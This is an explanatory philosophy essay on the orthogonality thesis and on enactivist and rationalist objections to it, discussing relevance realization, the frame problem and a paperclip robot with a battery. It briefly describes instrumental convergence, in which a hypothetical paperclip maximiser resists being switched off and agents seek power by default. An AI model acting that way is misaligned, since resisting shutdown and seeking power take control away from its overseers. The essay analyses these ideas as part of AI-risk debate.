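# Constitutive and rationalist objections to the orthogonality thesis

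## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and in what ways can it be denied?

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is roughly that intelligence and goals are independent, so a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, including goals that people would find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012. It has since served as a premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity, because it implies that a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without wanting good things.

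Two groups of critics, who have little contact with each other, object to the orthogonality thesis. One group draws on enactivist cognitive science, which explains thinking through the efforts of living bodies to keep themselves alive, and doubts that a mind with arbitrary goals would work at all. The other draws on Kant's ethics or on moral realism (the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants), and doubts that such a mind would be fully rational. People have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength, so what either group could show depends on which claim is meant.

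### Bostrom's statement and its exceptions

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Most people, for example, want their children to be well for its own sake, but want money as a means to other things. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

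The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an artificial agent whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It may know as much metallurgy, economics and human psychology as anyone, and it uses all of that knowledge to pursue this goal. Bostrom also imagines a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi forever. He thinks engineers would find it easier to build an AI with such goals than one with human-like values.

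By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or moral insight. To show how much this leaves out, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit: a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as everyone does, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he suffers like anybody else when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. Critics dispute whether Bostrom is entitled to define intelligence so narrowly. He does so because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful while falling short of every other standard of good sense.

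The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. To count as an agent's goal at all, a goal may also have to play a part in the agent's decisions, and that takes processing power. And an agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, grants in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient") or through other people (wanting to impress those who would like it to be less efficient). He also excludes goals so elaborate that the agent cannot function on any reasonable timescale, for example because it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is.

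The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also excludes some goals in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry that he and others last updated in 2025. These goals dictate how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about. An example is making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

None of these exceptions rules out the ordinary paperclip maximiser, whose goal is short to state and easy to check and does not refer to the agent's own mind. Finding more exceptions of this kind would therefore do little to help a critic. A significant objection must rule out goals that are simple and achievable, and must do so because of their content.

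The usual reason for doubting that a clever agent would reason its way out of such a goal is the Humean theory of motivation. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that a belief moves someone to act only when joined with a desire. Believing that the shop closes at six leads someone to leave the house only if they want something from the shop. Similarly, an agent with no desire to avoid wrongdoing might come to believe that turning people into paperclips is wrong and carry on doing it. Bostrom welcomes this support but denies that the thesis depends on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become as intelligent as one likes without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its makeup might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a human belief or desire, yet it still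 steers towards whatever goal its makers chose. Bostrom offers these only as ways the thesis could survive. A moral realist will particularly dispute that an agent could become that intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs, since most versions of realism lead us to expect that a great intelligence would discover moral truths.

Bostrom pairs orthogonality with a second thesis, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with widely different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser that stops people from switching it off is therefore consistent with orthogonality, since it wants to survive in order to make paperclips.

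### Three claims under one name

Bostrom words the thesis as a claim about possibility. For more or less every final goal and every level of intelligence, at least one possible agent has both. Yudkowsky stresses the words "at least one", because the claim covers the whole space of possible designs and a particular design may be unable to take on a particular goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of a reward-seeking agent, can only have goals about its sensory input, and nobody could easily rework it to value the existence of large diamonds. This limitation is not evidence against the possibility claim. Armstrong, who argues at length that such agents can exist, adds two clarifications. His claim concerns states, not histories, so it does not address whether an agent could keep its goal while becoming more intelligent. And since one can always make an agent less intelligent, the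 interesting question is whether highly intelligent agents can have a given goal.

A stronger claim is that people could build such agents. This does not follow from the possibility claim because, as Bostrom notes in a footnote, a pairing of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to engineer. Armstrong argues that people could build such agents if they can build human-level AI at all, but he admits that his arguments make this more likely without proving it. He falls back on a weaker claim, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's final goals could be.

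Yudkowsky's "strong form" of the thesis also concerns difficulty. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would not find it especially hard to work out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips without being paid for them can be at least as good at making them as these people, and its mind need not be twisted or inefficient. There is no difficulty beyond what the goal itself presents. This version has the merit of being open to refutation. It would be false if a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only through a blind spot that stopped it noticing how pointless paperclips are, and if that blind spot made it less intelligent than the people working for pay.

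An objection can count against the buildability claim without counting against the possibility claim. In his entry, Yudkowsky attributes one such objection to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, with a caveat about quoting him correctly. Christiano reportedly thinks there is a significant but less than even chance that only some achievable goals can stay stable in powerful real-world systems that reflect on themselves. This might be because trainers can supervise only goals defined over what the system senses. Intelligence and goals would then not vary freely in practice. But the excluded goals might be the human-friendly ones, so whether a failure of orthogonality would make AI safer depends on which goals it excludes.

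The strongest claim is that intelligence carries no information about goals. In terms of probability, for any goal G,

P(G | high intelligence) = P(G),

so that someone who learns that a mind is brilliant should not change their estimate of what it wants. The name of the thesis encourages this reading, because many people understand "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues for it. Armstrong in fact expects the makers of the first AIs to aim at a narrow target among all the possible goals, and he draws only a warning for them: high intelligence will not guarantee good goals, so they must work to put the goals in. The likelihood claim certainly does not follow from the possibility claim. A chair weighing ten tonnes is possible, and this tells a shopper nothing about what chairs weigh.

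Arguments about the danger of AI can rely on a weaker claim than the likelihood claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a modest version of the thesis, on which training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If agents with most possible final goals would seek power by default, then on this version nobody should be extremely sure, before releasing a system, that it will not seek power. To answer that argument, a critic would have to show that intelligence is very strongly correlated with decent goals.

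Several well-known criticisms of orthogonality concern only likelihood. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would by default also become morally competent. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Railton's suggestion is strictly compatible with the thesis as Bostrom stated it, but goes against the spirit of the thesis and, if true, would weaken the case that superintelligence is dangerous.

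Another way to deny the thesis appeals to competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but its author doubts that training, rivalry and self-modification would ever produce one. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept, and an agent devoted to it would have to keep translating it into each new physics it accepted, while competing with rivals that don't have to. The author expects the winners to value intelligence for its own sake, and says this should not reassure humans. The argument depends on there being rivals, and the author concedes that an agent that won outright before selection had time to act on it might lock in a petty goal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor calls the extreme version of this view the "Diagonality Thesis", which holds that final goals tend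 to converge to a single point as intelligence rises. Taylor does not accept it, and expects few readers to, because the standard mathematical theories of ideal agency leave the agent's preferences open.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the evidence that training will produce bizarre goals. Researchers have documented systems that were trained towards one goal but pursued another in new surroundings. According to the paper, none of these cases comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems. This objection does not challenge the possibility claim either.

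Refuting the possibility claim for a given goal also refutes the other two for that goal. If no possible agent could combine high intelligence with the goal of making paperclips, then nobody could build one, and anyone who learned that a mind was highly intelligent could rule out that goal. Refuting either of the other claims does not refute the possibility claim, so even strong evidence that intelligent machines usually turn out kind would not refute Bostrom's thesis.

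### Two senses of "must"

Anyone who denies the possibility claim has to say that a capable mind *must* have some end E. This "must" can state what an activity depends on, as in "a swimmer must breathe", since a swimmer who doesn't will soon stop swimming. It can also state a requirement that a person can break, as in "a witness must tell the truth", since a witness who lies is still a witness and may be a very effective one.

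A constitutive objection holds that a mind lacking certain ends or concerns would fail as a mind, and so could not be capable, because of how cognition works. Heylighen (2026) gives a recent example in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that values act as filters that pick out the few facts and options worth attending to, and that an intelligence that kept its values apart from its knowledge would face more possibilities than any physical computer could examine. On this account, a paperclip maximiser with that design would be no threat because it could not think well enough to carry out its plans.

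If "must" has the sense it has for the witness, the sentence means that a mind without E would be irrational. This is a rationalist objection, which holds that some ends are contrary to reason and that a fully rational agent would reject them. On this view, a paperclip maximiser could exist, run its factories well and outwit everyone who tried to stop it, but it would still be making a mistake, in something like the way that Parfit's man does when he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

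A constitutive objection, if sound, directly contradicts the possibility claim, using "intelligence" in Bostrom's own sense. A rationalist objection contradicts none of the three claims without a further premise connecting what reason requires to how capable minds behave. A strong version of that premise is that a mind good enough at planning and prediction must also be rational in the fuller sense, which would put the possibility claim in question. A weaker version, that such minds usually are, would affect only the likelihood claim. Bostrom anticipated the stronger version. He allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that an agent could be faultless at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

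Many Kantian philosophers call their position "constitutivism", the view that norms of reason or morality follow from what it is to be an agent. Despite its name, it belongs with the rationalist objections rather than the constitutive ones, for a reason that becomes clear only in the details of the Kantian argument.

Dung proposes a test that separates constitutive from rationalist objections. He argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that having certain final goals is a precondition for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities. He applies the test to two arguments and finds that neither is an attempt to show this. The first starts from the idea that a superintelligence would reason better about morality, as it would about everything else. Dung thinks this confuses being able to answer moral questions with caring about the answers. The second starts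 from moral realism and claims that abilities produce goals, whereas the test requires goals that make abilities possible. Rationalist objections in general also go from abilities to goals, while constitutive objections try to meet Dung's test.

Taken strictly, the test is a little too narrow. If high intelligence inevitably produced a certain goal, there would be no highly intelligent agents without that goal, or none that lasted. Bostrom's thesis would then be false, even though the goal was a product of intelligence and not a precondition for it. A rationalist can therefore still challenge the thesis by arguing that intelligence leads to certain goals. But the test does show that the rationalist must prove that intelligence cannot fail to produce the goal, since one capable agent that did not acquire it would refute the argument.

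Dung leaves the constitutive route open. Engineers train most current AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour that earns a reward its designers have specified. They can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose, even a video game score. But Dung says it is an open question whether they could use just any reward to produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they could not, a system's abilities would put some limit on its goals. Constitutive objectors believe that there is such a limit. They trace it to how a mind facing an unrestricted world can tell which of the world's countless facts matter, which a game score does not test.

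## Why would a mind need concerns of its own to tell what is relevant?

A guest making tea in a friend's kitchen looks for a kettle and some cups and ignores nearly everything else, such as the number of floor tiles and the make of the fridge. If the toaster starts smoking, she leaves the tea and deals with the toaster. She can't be checking every fact about the kitchen and rejecting the irrelevant ones, because that would take far longer than making tea. Enactivists think she can tell what is relevant because she has concerns of her own, meaning that some things are good or bad for her, and not only for someone who might be using her.

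From this kind of observation they argue that any capable mind must have concerns. The argument has four premises:

1. Real situations contain too many facts, options and consequences for any limited agent to search through.
2. A limited agent must therefore select what is relevant before it can reason about it.
3. An agent can select what is relevant only if something is good or bad for it.
4. Things can be good or bad only for a precarious system that maintains itself, which is a system that will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to stay in existence.

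It follows that only a precarious, self-maintaining system can be competent in open-ended situations. A machine whose makers simply installed its goal might do well at a narrow task, but could not be the wide-ranging planner Bostrom imagines. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) defend all four premises in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Other writers defend one or two, and some of them doubt the rest.

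### The frame problem

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in logic. In 1969, the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that to describe an action in a formal language, they had to state what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Painting a box doesn't move it, but a program can't infer this without a rule, and it would need an enormous number of such rules. Philosophers later widened the term to cover the difficulty of picking out what matters in a situation without first examining everything.

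Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot deduces the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off just after it proves that pulling a wagon out of the room won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers then build another robot that sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it is still listing things to ignore when the bomb goes off. The story supports premise 2. An agent can't select what is relevant by reasoning about every item in turn, since the sorting would take as long as the search it was meant to replace.

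Heylighen supports premise 1 with numbers. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible lines of play, more than there are particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible word sequences is

10,000^500 = 10^2000.

Faster machines barely help. With this method, a computer a billion times faster than today's could look only about six turns further ahead in chess, because 30^6 is close to a billion.

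These numbers rule out exhaustive search, but no good chess player, human or machine, has ever relied on it. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s by looking some way ahead, dropping unpromising lines and scoring the positions they reach. Rules of thumb that cut down a search in this way are called heuristics. Heylighen thinks hill-climbing is about the only heuristic that works for every kind of problem. The agent estimates how promising each immediate option is, takes the best, and backs up if it reaches a dead end. With b options at each of d steps, an agent that never has to back up makes b × d estimates, whereas exhaustive search has to cover b^d sequences. For chess that is 30 × 60, or 1,800 estimates. For the 500-word answer it is 5 million, which a computer can easily handle. Hill-climbing therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion, but its results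 are only as good as the agent's estimates.

Heylighen concludes that the agent needs values, because it has to judge which steps lead in the right direction before it knows how they will turn out. By "values" he means systematic preferences, or criteria for ranking options. A chess program's scoring formula fits this definition, though nothing is at stake for the program. So his figures support premises 1 and 2 but give very little support to premise 3. They also apply equally to every goal, since a machine devoted to human welfare has as many possible sentences to choose from as one devoted to paperclips.

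Jaeger and colleagues argue that heuristics only postpone the problem. To use a rule of thumb, an agent must recognise that its present situation resembles earlier ones in the ways that matter, which requires having already picked out the relevant features. "If an appliance is burning, unplug it" helps the guest only once she has noticed the smoke. Treating the selection of features as another search problem leads to a regress, because that search would need limits of its own, somebody would have to find those limits, and so on without end.

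They think the difficulty goes unnoticed because people study it in what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds", where someone has already specified the problem, including the available options and what counts as success. In chess, for example, the rules settle which moves are legal. Living things inhabit a "large world", where clues are scarce and often misleading, most problems are ill-defined, and new kinds of situation keep turning up. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter there, and the things that matter share no property by which to recognise them. If this is right, the chess figure understates the problem, because a chess player at least starts with a list of 30 moves.

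According to Jaeger and colleagues, algorithms exist only in small worlds, where a programmer has already fixed the terms in which problems are presented, so an algorithm never has to determine what is relevant. But this conclusion depends partly on their definition of an algorithm as something that operates inside a formal scheme laid down in advance. A program connected to a camera in the guest's kitchen receives light from the same toaster as she does. Its makers have fixed the format of its input, a grid of pixels, but not what will appear on the grid. The guest's retina also delivers its signals in a fixed format. Researchers have to build and test systems, rather than rely on a definition, to find out how much a system can learn to pick out from such signals.

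### How a living thing comes to have a stake

The thought behind premises 3 and 4 is older than enactivism. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1966 that a living thing is concerned with its own being because it must keep working to stay in existence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early AI, observed that any two situations are alike in countless ways. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) reports his view that an agent's goals and needs filter these similarities for relevance. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with AI is that computers don't give a damn.

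None of this explains how a physical system could come to care about anything. The enactivists' explanation starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. A cell turns nutrients into proteins and fats. Some of these form its membrane, which holds the cell's chemicals together so that it can make more. Unlike a car factory, the cell produces itself. Each process in the cell depends on others in the same cell, which enactivists call operational closure. A cell with operational closure still has to take in food and get rid of waste.

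A network of this kind is also precarious. Unlike a stone, a cell falls apart if it stops working. Heylighen points out that an AI program depends on electricity much as a cell depends on food, but if the power fails, the program stops and does nothing to restore it. Data centre staff maintain the power supply, which plays no part in the program's decisions.

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, credit Andreas Weber and Varela with first deriving purposes from self-production, in a 2002 paper that drew on Jonas and on Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. Since a cell's existence depends on what happens to it, some events are good for it and others are bad, whatever any observer thinks. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore define value as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process. This is the most careful defence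 of premise 4. It is a claim about what value is, and they do not use it to argue that machines without value would be incompetent.

Self-production alone does not let a system tell whether things are going well or badly for it. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that a self-producing system might be merely robust, surviving a range of disturbances without registering any of them. He therefore added a condition, adaptivity, which *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) quotes in full. The states in which a system can stay alive form a region with a boundary, and m is the system's distance from that boundary. A merely robust system has m greater than zero for the time being. When m gets small, an adaptive system responds differently depending on whether m is shrinking or growing, and acts to stop it from shrinking. It can therefore register that things are getting worse while it is still alive.

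Di Paolo and colleagues describe a sulphur bacterium in the seabed as adaptive because it survives a lack of oxygen by changing its internal organisation. A bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar also changes its relation to its surroundings, which they regard as the most basic form of agency.

Enactivists call what such a bacterium does sense-making, which means evaluating its surroundings by their consequences for its own survival. *Enactivism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of sucrose, which is food only because there are organisms that can live on it. A chemist could describe the molecule completely without mentioning food. The entry notes that some writers use "sense-making" only as a name for an organism's self-regulation, while many also claim that self-regulation brings with it a perspective, care, concern and meaning. It describes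 this further claim as the contentious part.

Each use creates a problem for the relevance argument. If self-regulation alone is enough to pick out what is relevant, engineers already know how to build regulators, and nothing in the argument rules out elaborate ones. If relevance requires care, premise 4 needs a further argument that self-maintenance produces care. Jonas's reason is that we are living things and know from our own case that life has an inner side. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that no rational argument will persuade a reader who can't see this for themselves.

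In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the theory into advice for engineers. They proposed that an artificial agent should generate and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions and regulate its interactions with its environment to stay viable. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, engineers have found it difficult to build systems that physically sustain themselves in this way.

### Relevance realization

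The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, coined the term "relevance realization" for the process by which a limited agent picks out what matters to it. In his earlier, economic account, an agent has limited time, energy and attention, and divides them by balancing opposed strategies, such as exploring against exploiting what it already knows, or concentrating its attention against spreading it. No single balance is right for every situation, so the agent keeps adjusting it according to how things are going. The guest concentrates on the tea but keeps a little attention spare, which is how she notices the smoke.

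Jaeger and colleagues think this account takes too much for granted, because an agent can divide its resources sensibly only if it already has a goal. They want to explain where goals come from, and they argue that self-production gives every organism at least the goal of staying alive. To this they add anticipation, which need not involve thought. A bacterium's machinery has a built-in "expectation" that more sugar lies in the direction of increasing concentration, because ancestors with that machinery survived. They also add affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a particular creature. Water is a thick syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill its way through, but thin and fluid to a porpoise. Goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another, since each action opens up some possibilities and closes off others,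 and new possibilities can suggest new goals. In their view, relevance realization is the continual adjustment of all three.

The argument for premise 3 is that "if you do not truly want or desire anything", you cannot realise what is relevant for you. The argument for premise 4 is that motivation comes from fragility and mortality. On this view, a system that can't die or be damaged has no reason to do anything, which is why somebody has to start an algorithm running.

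They also argue that relevance realization is not a computation, because nobody can list the relevant features of a large world in advance and any attempt to calculate them leads to the endless series of searches described above, yet organisms still find them. They support this with the work of Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who held that living things contain loops in which the parts produce one another, and that no algorithmic model can capture such a system completely. Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's later version of the theory adds a "starting problem", in which no part can begin to work until all of them are already present and working. Jaeger and colleagues compare the conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematics.

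If they are right, a program will never reproduce everything an organism does. But they accept that a program can approximate or mimic parts of it, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that some program could predict and plan extremely well. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, yet computers still prove theorems. The status of Rosen's result is also uncertain, since they describe it both as rigorous mathematics and as a conjecture, and write "if true" when drawing consequences from it.

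The endless series of searches also proves less than they suggest. It shows that an agent can't settle every question of relevance by explicit calculation. At some point the agent must respond to some features and not to others without first listing the alternatives. The bacterium does this. By their own account, trial and error among its ancestors settled which chemicals it reacts to. Nothing prevents trial and error from settling a computer program's reactions in a similar way. The claim about computation therefore adds little to the case against orthogonality, which depends on premises 3 and 4.

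### Cannon on defining the problem

The philosopher Michael Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same ideas to a different question, how to give AI systems values that agree with human ones. He thinks researchers have approached this wrongly because they treat intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Bostrom defines it this way, as do Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who call it the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Both definitions leave out the ability to work out what the problem is. A machine that solves climate change by getting rid of humans has solved the problem as stated, but has not understood which problem people wanted solved.

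Researchers usually respond by trying to state the objective better. In a more sophisticated version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it by watching what they do. Cannon thinks this still defines the problem from outside, only one level up. Enactivists instead treat deciding what the problem is as part of cognition. In their view, a cell that admits one molecule and keeps out another is already settling what counts as a problem for a thing like itself.

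He argues that what is valuable for an entity depends on what is relevant for it, which in turn depends on what kind of being it is. From this he infers that beings of similar kinds will share values, and that the way to align AI with humans is to make it as similar to them as possible. He calls this ontological alignment. The machine would have a body, live in a social and physical environment, extend its abilities with tools, and be precarious in the way that living things are. Its values would then arise from within, and nobody would have to specify them.

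The inference from similar kinds to shared values is weak. If values depend on kind, beings of exactly the same kind would value the same sorts of thing, but a small difference in kind could still make a large difference in values, and Cannon gives no reason to think otherwise. Even beings with the same values may come into conflict, as when two animals that each care about their own survival fight over the same food. Cannon concedes much of this. He notes that humans are very similar to one another, yet their nuclear weapons still threaten their own existence. He also suspects that an AI that was safer because it was more like us would lose some of the advantages of a tireless machine.

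His proposal supports premise 3, since he ties relevance to the kind of being an agent is, but it gives no reason to doubt Bostrom's thesis. The machine that removes humanity to fix the climate would still be very good at planning, even if we called it unintelligent for solving the wrong problem.

Cannon's idea could count against the thesis if a system that can't define its main problem also can't define the smaller ones it meets on the way. This has some force, because the smaller problems do need defining. A factory manager who wants more paperclips has to work out for herself whether the trouble lies in the steel, the staff or the tax bill. Defining such problems takes a standard of some kind, but the final goal provides one. The manager can judge her diagnosis by whether acting on it leads to more paperclips.

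### Must the values come from staying alive?

It seems reasonable that an agent can't select anything without some standard of what matters more. To conclude that a mind needs concerns of its own, an enactivist also has to show that this standard must come from the agent's own survival. The obvious test is a system that uses a standard somebody else has supplied.

Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses are its own. A program that learns to recognise pictures from human-supplied labels meets neither condition. A control system, such as an autopilot, continually checks how far it is from its target, but a designer chose the target. A reinforcement learner goes further and judges whole courses of action by their eventual results, but a designer still supplies the reward.

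The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning makes the point clearer. Many such systems learn to estimate the value of a situation s, which is the total reward they can expect from then on:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each later step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The system can use these estimates to judge which of its immediate options look promising, which is the guidance that hill-climbing needs. The formula works the same way whoever chose the rewards, and it has no term for the system's survival. Rafiee and Sutton regret that no AI system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation, and they want researchers to work on this. They don't say that a reward from outside prevents a system from evaluating what it does.

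Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, replies in effect that a system of this kind is only a tool, because its goals always come from outside and it acts on behalf of whoever supplied them. He lists seven marks of general intelligence, one of which is setting and adjusting one's own goals, so no tool has general intelligence. But this conclusion depends on counting goal-setting as part of intelligence, and Bostrom's sense of the word doesn't include it. *Transforming Agency* (2024) similarly denies that ChatGPT is an agent, because nothing about it is precarious and its training objectives come from outside. Whether a system is an agent in this sense is a separate question from how much it can do.

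The relevance argument also seems to use "good or bad for it" in two senses. Di Paolo and colleagues mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharin just as it would towards sugar, although saccharin doesn't feed it. The bacterium picks out saccharin because a sensor responds to it, not because saccharin benefits it. They also deny that a mutation could make poison good for an organism, since the mutant would still die of it. That is surely right about what is good for the mutant, but a mutant drawn to poison would still detect it and steer towards it, perhaps very skilfully.

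So what steers a system can differ from what benefits it. Premise 3 is plausible if "good or bad for it" refers to whatever steers the system, because a system that nothing steered would never select anything. Premise 4 is plausible if the phrase refers to what helps or harms the system, because only something that can perish or suffer damage can be helped or harmed in the relevant way. The argument needs the phrase to have the same meaning in both premises. Jaeger and colleagues may well be right that a being without desires can't realise what is relevant *for it*, but a capable machine only has to find what is relevant to its task.

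An enactivist can answer that steering won't stay reliable for long unless it is anchored in the life of the whole system. Di Paolo and colleagues have some evidence for this from simulated robots. They used artificial evolution to produce a two-wheeled robot that approached lights, together with a small circuit whose output rose as the robot got closer. The circuit responded positively to the left light sensor and negatively to the right one. This worked only because the robot approached with the light flickering in and out of the right sensor's range, then circled it with the light on the left. The researchers then let the connections between sensors and motors change to maximise the circuit's output. As the robot's movements changed, the output stopped tracking its progress towards the light. The robot ended up avoiding the light in a wide circle while the circuit's output was high. The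 researchers call this semantic drift.

They contrast it with an earlier robot by Di Paolo, whose artificial neurons adjusted their own connections to keep their activity within a certain range. Evolution had linked this internal balance to approaching lights. When the experimenter swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the lights but eventually began to approach them again, although no such swap had occurred during its evolution.

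These experiments are a good reason not to add a fixed "value module" to a system that keeps changing, though Di Paolo and colleagues accept that such modules work in robots with a narrow range of behaviour. The experiments are much weaker evidence that values must come from staying alive. In both cases the researchers decided that the robot should seek light. The robot that recovered did so because of how its standard was connected to the rest of its network. The researchers describe its internal balance as a minimal case of a self-sustaining identity, but the robot was not alive, and light helped it only through a link that artificial evolution had made. If anything, its goal came from outside and survived a large disturbance.

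Enactivists themselves have loosened premise 4. Di Paolo and colleagues reject the view that everything an organism values comes down to metabolism. A smoker's addiction may have a metabolic explanation, they say, but smoking isn't about survival in the way that breathing is. They list as unsolved the question of whether there could be genuine values without autopoiesis. *The Problem of Meaning* suggests that habits, such as drinking coffee on waking, sustain themselves somewhat as a cell does, and that a robot with self-sustaining patterns of behaviour could have norms without having a metabolism. On this version, a machine would need concerns of a sort but wouldn't have to be alive, and it is hard to see why a designer couldn't start such a pattern.

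Heylighen traces all value back to self-producing organisms, but he thinks that language models, which are not such organisms, absorb enough human values from text to focus on what is relevant. These claims are consistent. Shoppers can spend banknotes that only a central bank can issue. Similarly, values might originate only in living things and still help something that isn't alive identify what is relevant.

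The enactivist can still say that a borrowed standard will fail when circumstances change in ways its suppliers never imagined, whereas survival applies to every situation a creature could meet. But survival applies this widely only in the sense that anything that happens may help or harm the creature, and the creature still has to learn which events do which. The guest learned from other people or from experience that smoke from a toaster is dangerous, not by consulting her interest in staying alive. A goal such as making paperclips applies widely in the same sense, since almost anything that happens could make paperclips more or less plentiful, and an agent with that goal would also have to learn which events do what.

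## Which final goals would the relevance argument rule out?

If the relevance argument is sound, every capable mind has concerns of its own because it is precarious. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a capable mind could have, so an enactivist who wants to refute it still has to name some goals that a mind with concerns could not have.

### From "something" to "the same thing"

"Every capable mind cares about something" sounds much like "there is something that every capable mind cares about", but it is a far weaker claim. Every book has an author, and it doesn't follow that one person wrote all the books. If C(m, g) means that mind m cares about g, the weaker claim is

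∀m ∃g C(m, g)

and the stronger one is

∃g ∀m C(m, g).

The premise that nothing can be relevant to an agent unless something is good or bad for it supports only the weaker claim. A mind that cared only about paperclips would meet that condition.

Enactivists do have an argument for the stronger claim, because they also say where concerns come from. For Jaeger and colleagues, every organism has at least the goal of staying alive. But even this doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. For that, there has to be some goal that no capable mind could have:

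∃g ∀m ¬C(m, g).

All human beings want to breathe, but we can infer very little from this about what else they want. It rules out only desires that are incompatible with wanting to breathe. Similarly, a universal concern for one's own continuation rules out only the goals that conflict with it.

### A paperclip maker with a battery

Consider a robot whose final goal is to make paperclips and which runs on a store of energy. Simply running costs it 1 unit an hour. Operating its press costs another unit and produces 100 paperclips an hour, while an hour at the charger adds 5 units. The net effects are

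an hour at the press: −2 units, +100 paperclips

an hour at the charger: +4 units, no paperclips.

The store starts at 10 units. If it ever reaches zero, the robot's memory decays and nobody can restart it. A robot that never charges makes 500 paperclips in the five hours before its store runs out. If it charges for one hour in every three, it makes 1,600 in the first day and can continue indefinitely.

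This robot's final goal is still to make paperclips, yet it has a stake in what happens and can use that stake to rank what matters. A frayed charging cable matters to it, whatever colour the cable is. A free socket matters more than a new coil of wire when the robot has 2 units left, but less when it has 10. The robot also meets the enactivists' condition of adaptivity, since it detects how close it is to the limit and acts before reaching it.

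An enactivist may object that the robot values its survival only as a means. We can change that by making each hour of existence worth as much to it as 10 paperclips. It might then keep a larger reserve, but it would still spend most of its time at the press. Survival would crowd out paperclips only if it took absolute priority, so that the robot never accepted any extra risk for the sake of anything else and hardly left the charger. Living things don't behave like this, as Pacific salmon show when they swim upriver to spawn and die soon afterwards.

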